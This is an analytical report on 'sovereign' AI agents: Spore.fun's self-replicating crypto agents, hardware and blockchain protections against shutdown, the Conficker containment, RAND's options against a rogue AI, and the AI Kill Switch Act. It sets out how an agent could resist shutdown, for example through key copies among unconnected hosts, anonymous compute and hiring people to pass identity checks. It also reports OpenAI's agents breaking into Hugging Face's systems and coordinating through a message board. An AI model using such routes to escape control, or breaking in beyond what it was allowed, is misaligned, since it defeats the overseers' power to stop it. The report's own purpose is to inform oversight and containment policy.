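No descendant can have lasted five months, because the project was younger than that. Hu and Rong don't give a lifespan, an income or a cause of death for each agent. They collected posts only from the agent that survived and cite a fan-run wiki for the family tree, so the evidence on why the others failed is weak.

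The available evidence points mostly to the market. Buyers rushed into Adam's and Eve's coins almost immediately, but a "meme-coin winter" followed, and under the rules, any agent whose coin wasn't popular enough died. Snipers were a more direct threat. These traders, often automated, watched the public wallets that paid for new agents and bought up a coin's first supply before anyone else could, which left the new agent with hardly any market for its coin. Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out "Generation 1", which presumably means the first attempts at children, since the original agent survived.

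The developers responded by launching seven coins at a time and keeping the one that snipers had affected least, which angered ordinary buyers. A later version abandoned launches that looked suspicious and published a coin's address only when early buying seemed genuine. Because people wrote these defences, and Hu and Rong consider them crucial to the survival of later generations, Spore.fun is weak evidence that agents can survive without human help.

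Strangers could also change an agent's behaviour without touching its code, because every reply it received went into its memory. Trolls got one agent to repeat an insult by posting it repeatedly. Adam and Eve began with identical code, but after two weeks of different conversations, Adam rejected "human-interaction features" for its children, while Eve welcomed suggestions from people. Hu and Rong attributed this difference, which nobody could have predicted from the code, to different memories steering the same language model rather than to any intention.

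The study describes no attempt by an outsider to shut an agent down, so the deaths say little about how hard that would be.

### Four protections, and who can still intervene

Anyone who knows a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend the money in it. If an agent's software creates the key inside hardware that nobody can look into, no person ever has a copy, and there is no bank to freeze the account. But the agent still needs other people to accept its money. Companies that issue stablecoins, cryptocurrencies meant to keep a fixed value, can freeze them. Trading websites can stop listing the agent's coin, and services the agent depends on can refuse to serve it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) compares these measures to quarantining an invasive species that nobody can eradicate.

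The key sits inside a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Chipmakers developed it to let businesses process confidential data on rented machines. The chip can also produce an *attestation*, cryptographic evidence of which program is running inside, so outsiders can check that nobody has replaced the agent's code.

The owner can still turn the machine off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between keeping a computation secret, keeping it free from tampering, and keeping it available. Sealed hardware helps with the first two, but can't keep a computation available without power. A blockchain resists tampering and stays available, but normally doesn't keep data secret. This helps explain why projects such as Spore.fun combine sealed hardware with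 blockchains.

The developer may also have kept a way in, because the seal protects whatever program the developer put inside, including an instruction to stop on command. In 2024, the AI company Nous Research released an agent called tee_hee_he, which held the only credentials for its own X account and wallet. According to *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), the agent's sealed hardware had a timed-release recovery window. No developer could act as the agent during the run, but the window evidently allowed for recovery later.

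An agent also needs somewhere to run. In a *decentralised physical infrastructure network*, people rent out their computers for cryptocurrency, and software on a blockchain matches them with customers and handles payment. The customer doesn't need an account with a cloud company. Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, point to Venice.ai, which sells answers from open-weight models for cryptocurrency, also without accounts. Doing without accounts removes the step where a supplier would normally ask who the customer is.

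Each owner can still unplug their own machine, and a service like Venice can stop selling. How much that matters depends on how quickly the agent can find a replacement and how decentralised the network is. Allen and colleagues note that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". The team that built the Spore.fun agents also ran the network that hosted them, so a regulator would have known whom to contact first.

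These networks advertise savings of 50% to 85% over ordinary cloud companies. Allen and colleagues say that running a model is likely to be cheaper on them, but that very large jobs perform worse because the machines communicate over the public internet. Nobody has compared the costs systematically. The networks probably suit an agent whose small model fits on one machine better than one whose leading model has to be split across many.

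The blockchain itself is the hardest part to override. Thousands of computers hold copies of a large public blockchain and run the programs stored on it, known as smart contracts. Even a contract's author can't withdraw it unless they built in a way to do so. Most of the network has to agree to change the blockchain's record. In 2016, stopping one contract, The DAO, took a disputed change to the entire Ethereum network.

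But the ledger holds the money and the rules, not the model. Making thousands of computers repeat a large model's calculations would be far too expensive, so the model runs elsewhere, on a machine whose owner may be able to intervene. In an example from Allen and colleagues, a contract offers a bounty for vandalising the Washington Monument, and pays it after asking a language model whether news reports mention a detail that the vandal registered in advance. Nobody could delete the contract, but the model's supplier could refuse to answer. The supplier would need to know what the question was for, though, and asking whether an article mentions a red balloon sounds innocent. Somebody might also set up a service that never refuses.

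Spore.fun's agents also depended on X, and none of the four protections covered that dependence. X limits an account to 2,400 posts a day, requires a verified phone number for developer access and can suspend accounts it considers inauthentic. An agent that finds its buyers on X can lose most of its income if X suspends its account, even if its wallet and hardware are untouched.

### Sovereignty from the infrastructure

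In their 2026 paper, Hu and Rong use systems like Spore.fun to argue that an agent's sovereignty comes from where it runs. They consider an agent sovereign if, in practice, no single party can end it. They call the source of this protection *infrastructural sovereignty* and use *hardness* to mean how strongly the infrastructure resists interference.

Sovereignty in this sense can also be partial. Freysa, an AI agent in an online game, controlled a pot of prize money, and people could influence whether it paid out only by persuading it. Nobody could overrule that decision, but Freysa's other decisions had no such protection.

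The CNAS definition is instead based on what the agent can do and whether it pursues its own survival, so an agent can meet one definition but not the other.

| Agent | Sovereign under the CNAS definition? | Sovereign for Hu and Rong? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | No, they pursued a test score on OpenAI's machines | No, OpenAI could turn them off |
| A simple program on a blockchain that trades by fixed rules | No, it can't change its goals | Yes, if nobody can stop it alone |
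| A capable agent that pursues its own survival from a cloud account under a false name | Arguably, until someone finds it | No, the cloud company can close the account |
| A Spore.fun agent | Doubtful, because its developers fixed the rules it lived by | Yes, unless its developers have a kill switch |

Someone who tests only the model could miss the trading program. A clever agent on an ordinary server may do a great deal of harm before anyone finds it, and someone who looks only at infrastructure could miss that agent.

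Spore.fun's agents had money and offspring, which OpenAI's agents lacked. But the developers had built payment and reproduction into the software, so the model didn't have to work out either. OpenAI's agents were far better at breaking into systems and working together. An agent that combined these abilities with Spore.fun's infrastructure would be much harder to deal with than either group of agents, and nothing in the two cases suggests that combining them is technically difficult.

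Hu and Rong give conflicting accounts in two papers of how sovereign Spore.fun's agents were. In 2025, after interviewing the project's developers, they wrote that the developers could end any agent at will with a "kill switch". In 2026, they called the project "near-maximally sovereign" and wrote that even its developers can't terminate an agent. The developers may have removed the switch in between. If they didn't, the 2025 account is more credible, because it comes from a study of the project, while the 2026 paper is mainly theoretical and uses Spore.fun as an illustration.

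### Why nobody seems to be responsible

Hu and Rong's (2026) other main claim is that this infrastructure divides accountability among so many parties that almost none remains. They divide the system into six layers: cables, internet protocols, the blockchain, the marketplace for computing, the sealed hardware, and the agent itself. Cable companies carry traffic without reading it. The computers that maintain a blockchain process any payment that follows the rules. The owner of a rented machine can't see what runs in its sealed part, and the chip's manufacturer can't get in either. The agent makes the decisions, but nobody can sue it because it isn't a legal person.

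The argument is more convincing about blame than about control. The owner of a sealed machine may not be at fault for what an agent does in it. Hu and Rong are right that such an owner can't obey an order to block a particular kind of content, but an order to disconnect a particular machine is much easier to obey, provided investigators can find the machine.

Their definition also excludes only intervention by one party acting alone. They accept that several parties together, such as the operators of a blockchain, might stop an agent that none could stop separately. The DAO shows that this can happen and how much disagreement it can cause. A network's members might not go to that trouble for an agent that was only annoying.

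### Does a wallet make an agent independent?

A wallet lets an AI agent pay without asking a person each time, which software can also do through an ordinary payment company. Companies that sell these wallets often say they make agents autonomous, because an agent can then earn and spend money by itself. Allen and colleagues consider this a misconception. They distinguish *intelligence autonomy*, the ability to act on what a system perceives and learns, from *execution autonomy*, resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. A wallet doesn't make a model more intelligent or its servers harder to turn off. Allen and colleagues call what the wallet adds automation, and point out that the agent's operators can still shut down its model or machines.

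The objection holds for a wallet by itself. Sealed hardware answers part of it, since the machine's owner can no longer take the agent's money, read its memory or rewrite its instructions. But the owner can still turn the machine off. Sealed hardware can also make the agent more fragile, because if the only copy of the key is in one sealed chip and that chip is destroyed, no one can reach the money, including the agent.

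To survive this, an agent would need copies of its key and memory in sealed machines with different owners. If each machine had a 10% chance of going offline in any month, an agent on one machine would have a 28% chance of lasting a year. If it used three machines and replaced any it lost by the end of the month, its chance would be almost 99%.

That calculation assumes that the machines fail independently. A flaw in a chip they all used, or an order to the company that coordinated them, could bring down all three at once. The objection therefore applies fully to an agent with a wallet and one host, but is much weaker for an agent with backups among unconnected owners. Allen and colleagues also name "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the possible results of combining AI with decentralised systems, and call for research into which of these threats are realistic.

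### People who want agents to be unstoppable

Developers released tee_hee_he and the Spore.fun agents on purpose and tried to put them beyond human interference. The agents did not escape, so better containment at AI companies would not have prevented their release.

The people involved have different motives. Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami (2024), in *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain*, want to create an artificial agent that lives "for itself, not as a tool for humans". They tested a self-copying contract on a test network in 2022. Nous Research, in *setting your pet rock free*, wants to prove that no person is secretly controlling the agent. This is a reasonable aim, because a person can easily post on X and pretend to be a machine.

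Truth Terminal is an AI account on X that the researcher Andy Ayrey began as performance art. It persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to send it $50,000 in bitcoin, and a meme coin associated with it later reached a valuation of $1 billion. Hu and Rong consider Truth Terminal less sovereign than Spore.fun because it depended on one social network, but the case still shows how readily people will give money to a machine they find entertaining.

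Some companies use the independence of AI agents as a selling point. EigenCloud's *The sovereign AI agent era is here* advertises an AI cartoonist that "earns for its survival", but it also says that people help to improve the cartoonist, so the agent is not fully independent. Phala promotes Spore.fun as a step towards artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most tasks. Both companies have a reason to exaggerate how independent the agents are.

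The forum post *ode to tunnel vision* expresses alarm that people had built a $10 billion market around "commercializing rogue AI" by December 2024 without much public reaction. That figure, the combined market value of decentralised agents, reflects speculators' enthusiasm more than the number of agents that nobody can stop, but speculation on that scale can fund many attempts to build them.

An agent with devoted supporters might not need to earn anything. Hu and Long built a website where people design an AI agent to act for them after they die. The site only simulates the agents and has not released any. One participant wanted an agent to keep improving their photos for ever. Another liked the idea of grandchildren making offerings to an ancestor by sending the agent cryptocurrency, which it would spend on its own computing.

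In Hu and Long's design, the agent spends no more than the return on its savings. The earlier estimate for an agent that buys cheap answers was $250 a month. Savings of $75,000 earning 4% a year would cover that indefinitely, as long as the monthly bill and the rate of return stayed the same. The original Spore.fun agent had more than $75,000 in its wallet, although the value of cryptocurrency can fall quickly.

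An agent could also become uncontrollable if its owner died or lost the key. Hu and Fangting explore this in design fiction written as a technical standard from 2035. In their account, an agent on a blockchain stops only when it runs out of money, and anyone can revive it by topping up its wallet, even decades later. For an agent that uses a language model, this would work only if somebody had also kept its memory and could still run a suitable model. The imaginary standard requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. Hu and Fangting then look for ways around this rule, and find that an agent could become its own heir by hiring people to pass the identity checks.

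The best chance to guarantee an off switch for these agents is before release, while the developer still decides what goes into the sealed program. Hu and Rong suggest studying limits that developers could build in at that stage and outsiders could verify. Attestation might help, because a host could refuse to run any agent without proof that its program includes a way to stop it. However, developers who wanted an unstoppable agent would look for a host that didn't require this proof.

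## How to stop software that no one controls

If a developer releases an agent without an off switch, others have to find a way to stop it. Security companies faced a similar problem in 2008 with Conficker, a worm that infected millions of computers. According to Hermes, CNAS wants its proposed public-private body to follow the Conficker Working Group, the alliance of companies and researchers that fought the worm. Hermes calls the worm's "defeat" the internet's finest hour.

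The group's own review, *Conficker Working Group* (2011), concludes that the group largely stopped the Conficker worm's author from using the infected computers, but failed to clean them. The Rendon Group, a consultancy, wrote the review for the US Department of Homeland Security. It interviewed 15 of the working group's members and let them comment on a draft.

### How Conficker spread and took orders

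On 23 October 2008, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows that let an attacker run programs on somebody else's computer without logging in. The Conficker worm appeared 29 days later and used the flaw to copy itself between computers without anyone clicking on anything. SRI, a research institute, saw the number of infected computers probing its sensors rise overnight from about 3,000 an hour to 115,000.

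The patch protected any computer that had it, but one security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009. By then a second version of the worm was also spreading through USB sticks and weak passwords. The worm infected computers at Britain's defence ministry and in the French and German militaries.

Conficker did little by itself. Its purpose was to build a *botnet*, a network of infected computers that one person can command remotely. Each day, the worm calculated a new list of 250 random-looking web addresses and tried to fetch instructions from them. The worm's author, who knew the formula, could reach the infected computers by registering just one of the addresses. Encryption prevented anyone else from taking command by registering an address first.

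### Blocking the addresses

Researchers worked out the formula from the worm's code, which let them calculate the lists in advance. At first, a few of them bought the addresses one at a time. In February 2009 the registries, which manage address endings such as .com and .org, began to register or block them in bulk. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet addresses, waived its fees. The group pointed the addresses at its own servers, known as *sinkholes*, so that infected computers connected to those servers when they checked for orders. These connections also helped the group estimate how many computers were infected. When Microsoft announced the group on 12 February, the group already held every address on the lists for the next ten days.

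The author responded within weeks with a third version that generated 50,000 web addresses a day, of which each infected computer tried 500. The addresses used more than 100 endings, most of them run by individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to get over 100 countries to cooperate, and nearly all of them agreed to help. But computers with this version could also pass updates directly to each other, without using a web address.

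Blocking had to be almost perfect. An error rate of one in 10,000 would leave about nine addresses open in a year at 250 addresses a day, and five open every day at 50,000. But a single error mattered less with the third version. If each computer chose its 500 addresses at random, one open address would reach only 1% of the infected computers in a day. With the earlier versions, it could reach every infected computer that was online.

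In March the group missed two addresses, or three according to another passage of the review, and nearly a million computers upgraded to the third version that spring. On 7 April the author used the direct connections to send those computers another update, which installed a spam program and fake antivirus software. The update was set to remove itself on 3 May, which suggests that the author had rented the botnet to criminals. The author had sent nothing more when the consultants finished their review in June 2010.

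### What the group achieved

One security company estimated that the worm infected 15 million computers at its peak. Others thought that was too high, but almost everyone agreed that it infected more than five million. A year after the worm appeared, between five and thirteen million computers still had one of the first two versions. The range is wide partly because several computers can share one internet address. By then, the third version had declined from over a million addresses to between 300,000 and 400,000.

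At least five million computers were still infected when the consultants wrote their review. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's materials, reports infected addresses on more than 12,000 networks on any given day. It gives no total for computers, and describes infection as a sign that a machine is very old and neglected.

Members thought their biggest success was keeping the author from controlling the botnet. They managed this for most of the infected computers, but the April update reached the rest. The author also does not seem to have tried very hard. Publicity may have deterred the author, or the author may never have planned anything worse. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to an arrest, but the author's identity was still unknown in 2010.

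Some members called the clean-up an "absolute failure". Others doubted that it had ever been possible, since it depended on millions of owners, many of whom didn't know their computers were infected. Countries with many pirated copies of Windows had particularly many infections, because owners of those copies were less likely to install the patch.

The group is also an odd model for a public-private body, because the US government was largely absent. One member described its part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". The government had, however, funded SRI's research on the worm. It also paid for the review, which, according to a notice on the NANOG mailing list, was meant as an example for later groups.

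Volunteers with other jobs did most of the work, and many burned out. According to ICANN (2010), the containment effort lasted nearly a year. An earlier attempt to block a botnet called Srizbi failed after about two weeks, when the company buying the addresses could no longer afford them. The review recommends planning for a long effort, hiring two or three permanent staff and giving experts an official way to warn the government.

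A new group might find many members. In August 2026, more than a hundred technology companies signed a letter calling for government and industry to defend themselves together against AI-related cyber threats, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and 100 Other Companies Call For Action* (2026).

### Where the comparison with an agent holds

Like a sovereign agent, Conficker ran on machines with many owners and had no known operator whom a court could order to stop it. The group contained Conficker fairly well for over a year without removing most of its copies.

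But containment worked because Conficker needed orders. Without them, the infected computers mostly sat idle or infected others. A sovereign agent makes its own decisions, so there are no orders to cut off. Blocking its messages might stop its copies from coordinating, but each copy could carry on alone.

| | Conficker | An agent that runs its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what it does next | Its author | The agent |
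| What happens after a block | Nothing, until the author writes a new version | The agent can look for another route |
| What it runs on | Almost any unpatched Windows computer | From one good processor for a small model to a rack of data-centre chips for a leading one |
| How it might give itself away | Calls to addresses that researchers can predict | Large downloads, heavy computing and payments |

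The worm changed only when its author released a new version, which took weeks. Between releases, every copy followed a formula that researchers could calculate. An agent could choose a new meeting place whenever it lost one, as OpenAI's agents did when the company replaced the server they had been using as a message board. The worm that Guan and colleagues built in a laboratory could also plan a different attack for each machine.

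The Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, used so little computing power that the owners of infected computers rarely noticed it. A leading AI model is easier to detect because it needs data-centre chips, whose owners will notice if nobody pays for them, though a small model is easier to hide.

Defenders could also make break-ins harder. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports that security experts think familiar security measures and policy choices can largely control the risk from AI models. Conficker partly supports this view, because the patch worked on every computer that had it. But a third of Windows computers still lacked the patch months later, and an agent that needs only a few machines could look for those whose owners are slow to update.

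### Hosts, payments and networks

The Conficker group got its power from the registries, which controlled the domain names the worm needed. They could act against the worm even though they had not written it and did not own the infected computers. A self-funding agent likewise depends on cloud companies, suppliers of model answers, payment services and network operators. Any of these can cut the agent off without the developer's help, which matters most when the agent runs an open-weight model. This happened on a small scale in the July attack, when the cloud company Modal locked OpenAI's agents out of a machine at Hugging Face's request.

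Cloud companies are in the best position to stop an agent because they can shut it down at once. A network operator can only cut a machine off from the internet, which leaves the model running but unable to earn, pay or copy itself elsewhere. Agents hosted on blockchains avoid some of these dependencies, but they still need somebody's hardware and a connection.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require firms that host and run models to secure the systems they control. That would help against break-ins, but an agent that opens an account and pays its bills doesn't need to break in, so hosts would also need a way to recognise it.

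Software that no one controls is difficult to recognise because such agents would be rare among ordinary customers. Suppose, for illustration, that a cloud company has a million customers, ten of which are rogue agents, and a test that catches 90% of agents but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag nine agents and about 10,000 innocent customers. The company could not close all those accounts, and checking each one would take time and money. Any test for something so rare has this problem unless false alarms are even rarer.

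The Conficker group had a much easier test, because it could calculate which addresses the worm would try. Even so, some of those addresses already had legitimate owners. One belonged to Southwest Airlines, which redirected it before millions of infected computers could overload the airline's website. The group usually investigated before taking an address from someone, and quickly corrected its few known mistakes. According to some analysts, Chinese authorities simply took over every .cn address on the list.

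Whoever cuts an agent off also has to tell the other companies it might turn to. If one cloud company closes an account without telling the others, the agent can open another elsewhere. Companies don't like discussing their customers with competitors, but the Conficker group overcame a similar reluctance by keeping its data at Georgia Tech, a university that all its members accepted as neutral.

Governments would also have difficulty establishing who or what was behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the source was a key need because it would shape the international response.

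### RAND's three last resorts

All these methods assume that people can find the agent and act before it spreads too far. RAND, a US research organisation that often works for the government, has also considered what options might remain if they don't. *How to kill a rogue AI* (Keating, 2026) described RAND's analysis on the news site Vox in January.

The study had appeared two months earlier. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assumes that an AI is spreading around the world, could function without human maintainers and threatens a catastrophe. Vermeer considers only methods that the United States might use alone, at short notice and with global effect.

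The first option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At its peak of about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire, enough to destroy many small components.

But one explosion produces a field close to that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. Buildings with windowless metal walls also reduce the field tenfold, and large data centres may have similar shielding. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much equipment would fail without setting off an explosion.

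The explosions would do enormous harm to everyone else, especially by damaging power grids. The AI might recover from backups while people struggled without electricity or communications. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate.

**Shutting down the internet** would slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to work together. One of the three methods Vermeer examines is to get the largest network operators to stop announcing the routes that traffic follows. The United States would need control of nearly all of these operators at once, and most are probably abroad.

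Another option is to shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer considers this perhaps the most practical of the three options. However, many networks keep copies of the records, so most lookups would continue to work for about a day. The AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

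The last way is to disconnect cables and the buildings where networks join. There are more than 1,000 of these buildings and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Cutting the busiest connections would slow traffic severely but not stop it.

Any of these shutdowns would disrupt banking, public safety, traffic control and industry. The AI would still be on the machines it had already reached, and people would have to find and remove it without the internet, whereas the Conficker group relied on email to coordinate several hundred people.

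**Using other AI against it.** The third option is to release software that spreads to the same machines as the rogue AI. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves widely and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. It could openly use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the computing power it could steal.

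Using other software against the rogue AI would do less damage than the other options, but it is also the most speculative. A hunter restrained enough to be safe might be too weak to defeat the rogue AI, while one with fewer restraints might itself escape control. Vermin should have a kill switch, but the rogue AI might find it and use it to shut them down. If a government released vermin without one, it would not be able to control them either.

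Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, so preventing a crisis is of the highest importance, and that governments should plan together before one happens. The options could be combined, with the pulse as a last resort, but even the combination might fail.

These conclusions apply to a much more dangerous AI than an early sovereign agent is likely to be. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and says they would probably be better wherever people can identify the targets. An agent paying for a few servers would probably be such a case.

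Preparation could also make some drastic measures less harmful. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) recommends "analogue resilience" alongside political measures and defensive AI. If hospitals and power companies could work for a few days without the internet, a government could disconnect a region with far less harm.

### Fight it or live with it

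Dean Ball instead concludes from the difficulty of stopping such agents that society should fight the harmful ones and look for a kind of symbiosis with the rest. In Hyperdimensional, he calls self-sovereign AI inevitable and argues that a complete ban would shut lawful agents out of honest work and push them towards crime, much as the War on Drugs worsened some of the drug trade's harms.

Ball proposes a system of permanent identifiers, comparable to Social Security numbers. An agent working for a person would carry an identifier linking it to that person, who could then be held accountable. An agent with no owner would have its own. If it committed crimes, companies could refuse to deal with it and freeze its assets, while law-abiding agents could keep trading. People could still post anonymously online, but nobody could rent large amounts of computing anonymously. Agents without owners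 would also face limits on buying property or operating machinery.

One version of the plan would punish a whole model family for the crimes of some of its members. Ball hopes this would give the AI agents that increasingly do AI companies' research a reason to align their successors well. This would work only if those agents cared what happened to other copies of a future model. Collective punishment might also encourage a criminal agent to switch to a model with a better reputation.

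A more basic weakness of the identifiers is that a rogue agent would have every reason to pose as a person or pay one to open accounts for it. Ball accepts that people would need identifiers too, and that nobody is close to building the system. Ball also doubts that the US government could lead the work, because it lacks the competence and Americans distrust federal identity schemes.

Ball also argues that banning open-weight models would not prevent self-sovereign AI, and that people might need more open-weight models to defend themselves. A ban would come too late for today's models, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. It could still keep people who want to release agents from getting stronger models. Defenders can usually rent the best closed models, although the suspension of Anthropic's models in summer 2026 showed that they can lose access overnight.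 Open weights would protect defenders from losing access this way, but they would protect agents too.

In an angry comment under Ball's essay, a reader objects that people at AI companies keep calling the outcome inevitable while building the technology. The reader has identified a real gap in the argument, because how capable the first sovereign agents are, and how soon they appear, depends partly on what a small number of companies choose to train.

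In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement that would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities while letting people keep using current, safe applications. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Getting rival governments to sign and obey the agreement would be very hard, and the agreement would not remove models that people already have.

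Prevention can be worthwhile even if Ball is right that some agent will eventually get loose. If the chance of a serious release is 50% a year, the chance of getting through five years without one is about 3%. If prevention cuts the annual risk to 10%, the chance of getting through those five years rises to 59%. A release is still almost certain in the long run, but people have gained years to improve their defences.

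Those defences could protect against dangers that better training at one company cannot prevent. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that if society could stop a superintelligent AI from doing harm, people would be protected whether the AI was misaligned or was obeying a criminal or a hostile state. The essay cites another RAND paper, which gives an optimistic assessment of protecting critical infrastructure from such an AI. That is compatible with Vermeer's pessimism, because a power company can protect its own systems without removing the AI from everyone else's.

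Ball's plan for coexistence also needs some of this protection. Blacklisting and frozen assets deter an agent only if it still depends on companies that can refuse to serve it. An agent that could take whatever compute it needed would have little reason to register. Preventing or delaying such agents would give people time to build the identity system while agents still needed human cooperation.

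## The AI Kill Switch Act and the switches companies hold

A model is far easier to stop while it runs only on its developer's machines than after copies have spread. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US bill, would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to stop their models and would let the government order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

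OpenAI had disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack two days earlier, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) calls the attack "the breach behind the bill". But the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, before anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack. The shutdown of two Anthropic models in June fits the timing better, and Lieu cites it as evidence that the government needs new powers.

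### The shutdown of June 2026

On 12 June the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's two most powerful models. According to Lieu, the government had concluded that the models' safeguards against misuse could not stop catastrophic cybersecurity incidents. The directive applied only to foreign nationals, but according to the Carnegie Endowment, it effectively disabled the models for every customer. Presumably Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign.

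The June shutdown clearly showed that a company can switch off a hosted model, but the process for deciding to do so worked less well. Lieu describes the directive as a "blunt trade instrument" not designed for AI emergencies, and objects that officials could choose only between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world". No rule defined when a model was too dangerous to offer, so customers had little basis for guessing when the two models might return.

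Europeans had a different complaint, that a decision in Washington had cut off European businesses that had no part in the dispute and no way to appeal. Three days after the directive, Euronews' *Washington, Anthropic, and the AI kill switch* (2026) asked whether Europe could "actually build tech independence". Running an open-weight model on European machines would prevent such a cutoff, but it would also remove the developer's kill switch.

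### Which companies the bill covers

The bill applies to a company only if the computing power used to develop its AI system costs more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. At the late November price of $2.95 an hour for an H100 chip, $100 million would rent 10,000 chips for about 141 days. The company must also offer the system to others, for instance through a website or a programming interface, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

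Both tests have odd effects. The first depends on current prices, so a system could fall outside the law when chip rental gets cheaper, without becoming any less dangerous. The second depends on the previous year's revenue from "such technology". If that means each model separately, a model released in March would be exempt until at least the following January, because it had no revenue the year before. People know least about how a model behaves in its first months. If the phrase covers a company's whole line of models, the problem remains only for new companies.

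The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could correct some of this. It would have to update the definitions, through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after. In doing so, it would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the system's capabilities and how its developer makes the weights available. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

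### Slower, smaller and complete stops

Each company would need to be able to stop its model from producing answers, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. When writing the detailed rules, DHS would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version. That last option might have made the June shutdown less disruptive, if an earlier model had been safe enough to replace the two that Anthropic withdrew.

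Companies already sell tools for some of the more limited shutdowns. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, for instance, lets a business halt the agents it manages, but only the model's developer or the owner of the machines it runs on can stop the model itself. Chips that need a valid licence to operate would add a hardware control that could still work if the software controls failed.

Being able to stop only some agents is useful because people are more willing to do it. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff decided that agents using a software server as a message board didn't justify stopping a large test. They might have been more willing to pause only the agents that were posting. But staff may pause a few agents, consider the problem solved, and leave thousands of others running with the same reason to misbehave.

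The bill is weak here because it requires companies to have a switch but doesn't expressly require them to test it. DHS could require tests through its rules, and it would have to publish voluntary standards for shutdowns within 180 days. A company could also escape punishment if its switch failed. The bill excuses any violation caused by a technical defect that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it, even if the company discovers the defect during an emergency.

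### Who could give the order

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security, again acting through CISA's director, could order a company to act. The action would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would also have to preserve the system's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials would then check its compliance, visiting the site if necessary.

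A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. The department would have five days to reply, and no reply would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. A mistaken shutdown could last a week before the department had to answer, which would be a serious problem if hospitals or banks depended on the model. But a slower process would be worse in a real emergency.

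A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. A company that only just passes the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so even the smaller fine could exceed that. A system would have to earn about $7.3 billion a year for its daily revenue to match the larger fine.

If a company still refused, the government would have trouble shutting the system down. The most direct method is to cut off the electricity, but in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), Colgan, a political scientist at Brown University, and three co-authors conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this fast enough. On-site backup power also kept data centres running in two recent cases when they lost their connection to the grid. The four researchers expect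 a forced shutdown to go through the courts, and they criticise current proposals because these settle who should decide on a shutdown but not how to carry it out. That criticism applies fairly well to this bill, which lets DHS refer a violation to the Attorney General, who could sue, but gives no official the power to turn off a machine.

### An incident has to come first

The order also depends on DHS finding that a "covered incident" has already occurred. That term includes interference with a lawful shutdown, a system hiding what it is doing from its monitors, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. It also includes a "loss-of-control scenario", for which a system only has to pursue a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, so the assistant that booked its owner into months of fitness classes might qualify. The Reuters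 article *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes this scenario as a risky action that the developer didn't intend, but the bill's definition doesn't mention risk.

So the government could act before anyone died, but only after the system had done something. In June the complaint was that the models' guardrails were too weak, so the bill's emergency power would probably not have covered that case. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), is broader than the bill's text and refers to ordering a shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Officials who wanted to act before any incident might have to go back to the blunt trade instrument, which the bill leaves in place.

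Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced an alarm to the agents' message board. If that had counted as an incident, the report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. The reports would be exempt from freedom of information laws, so a company like Hugging Face might never see a warning another company had filed.

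### Where the bill stands

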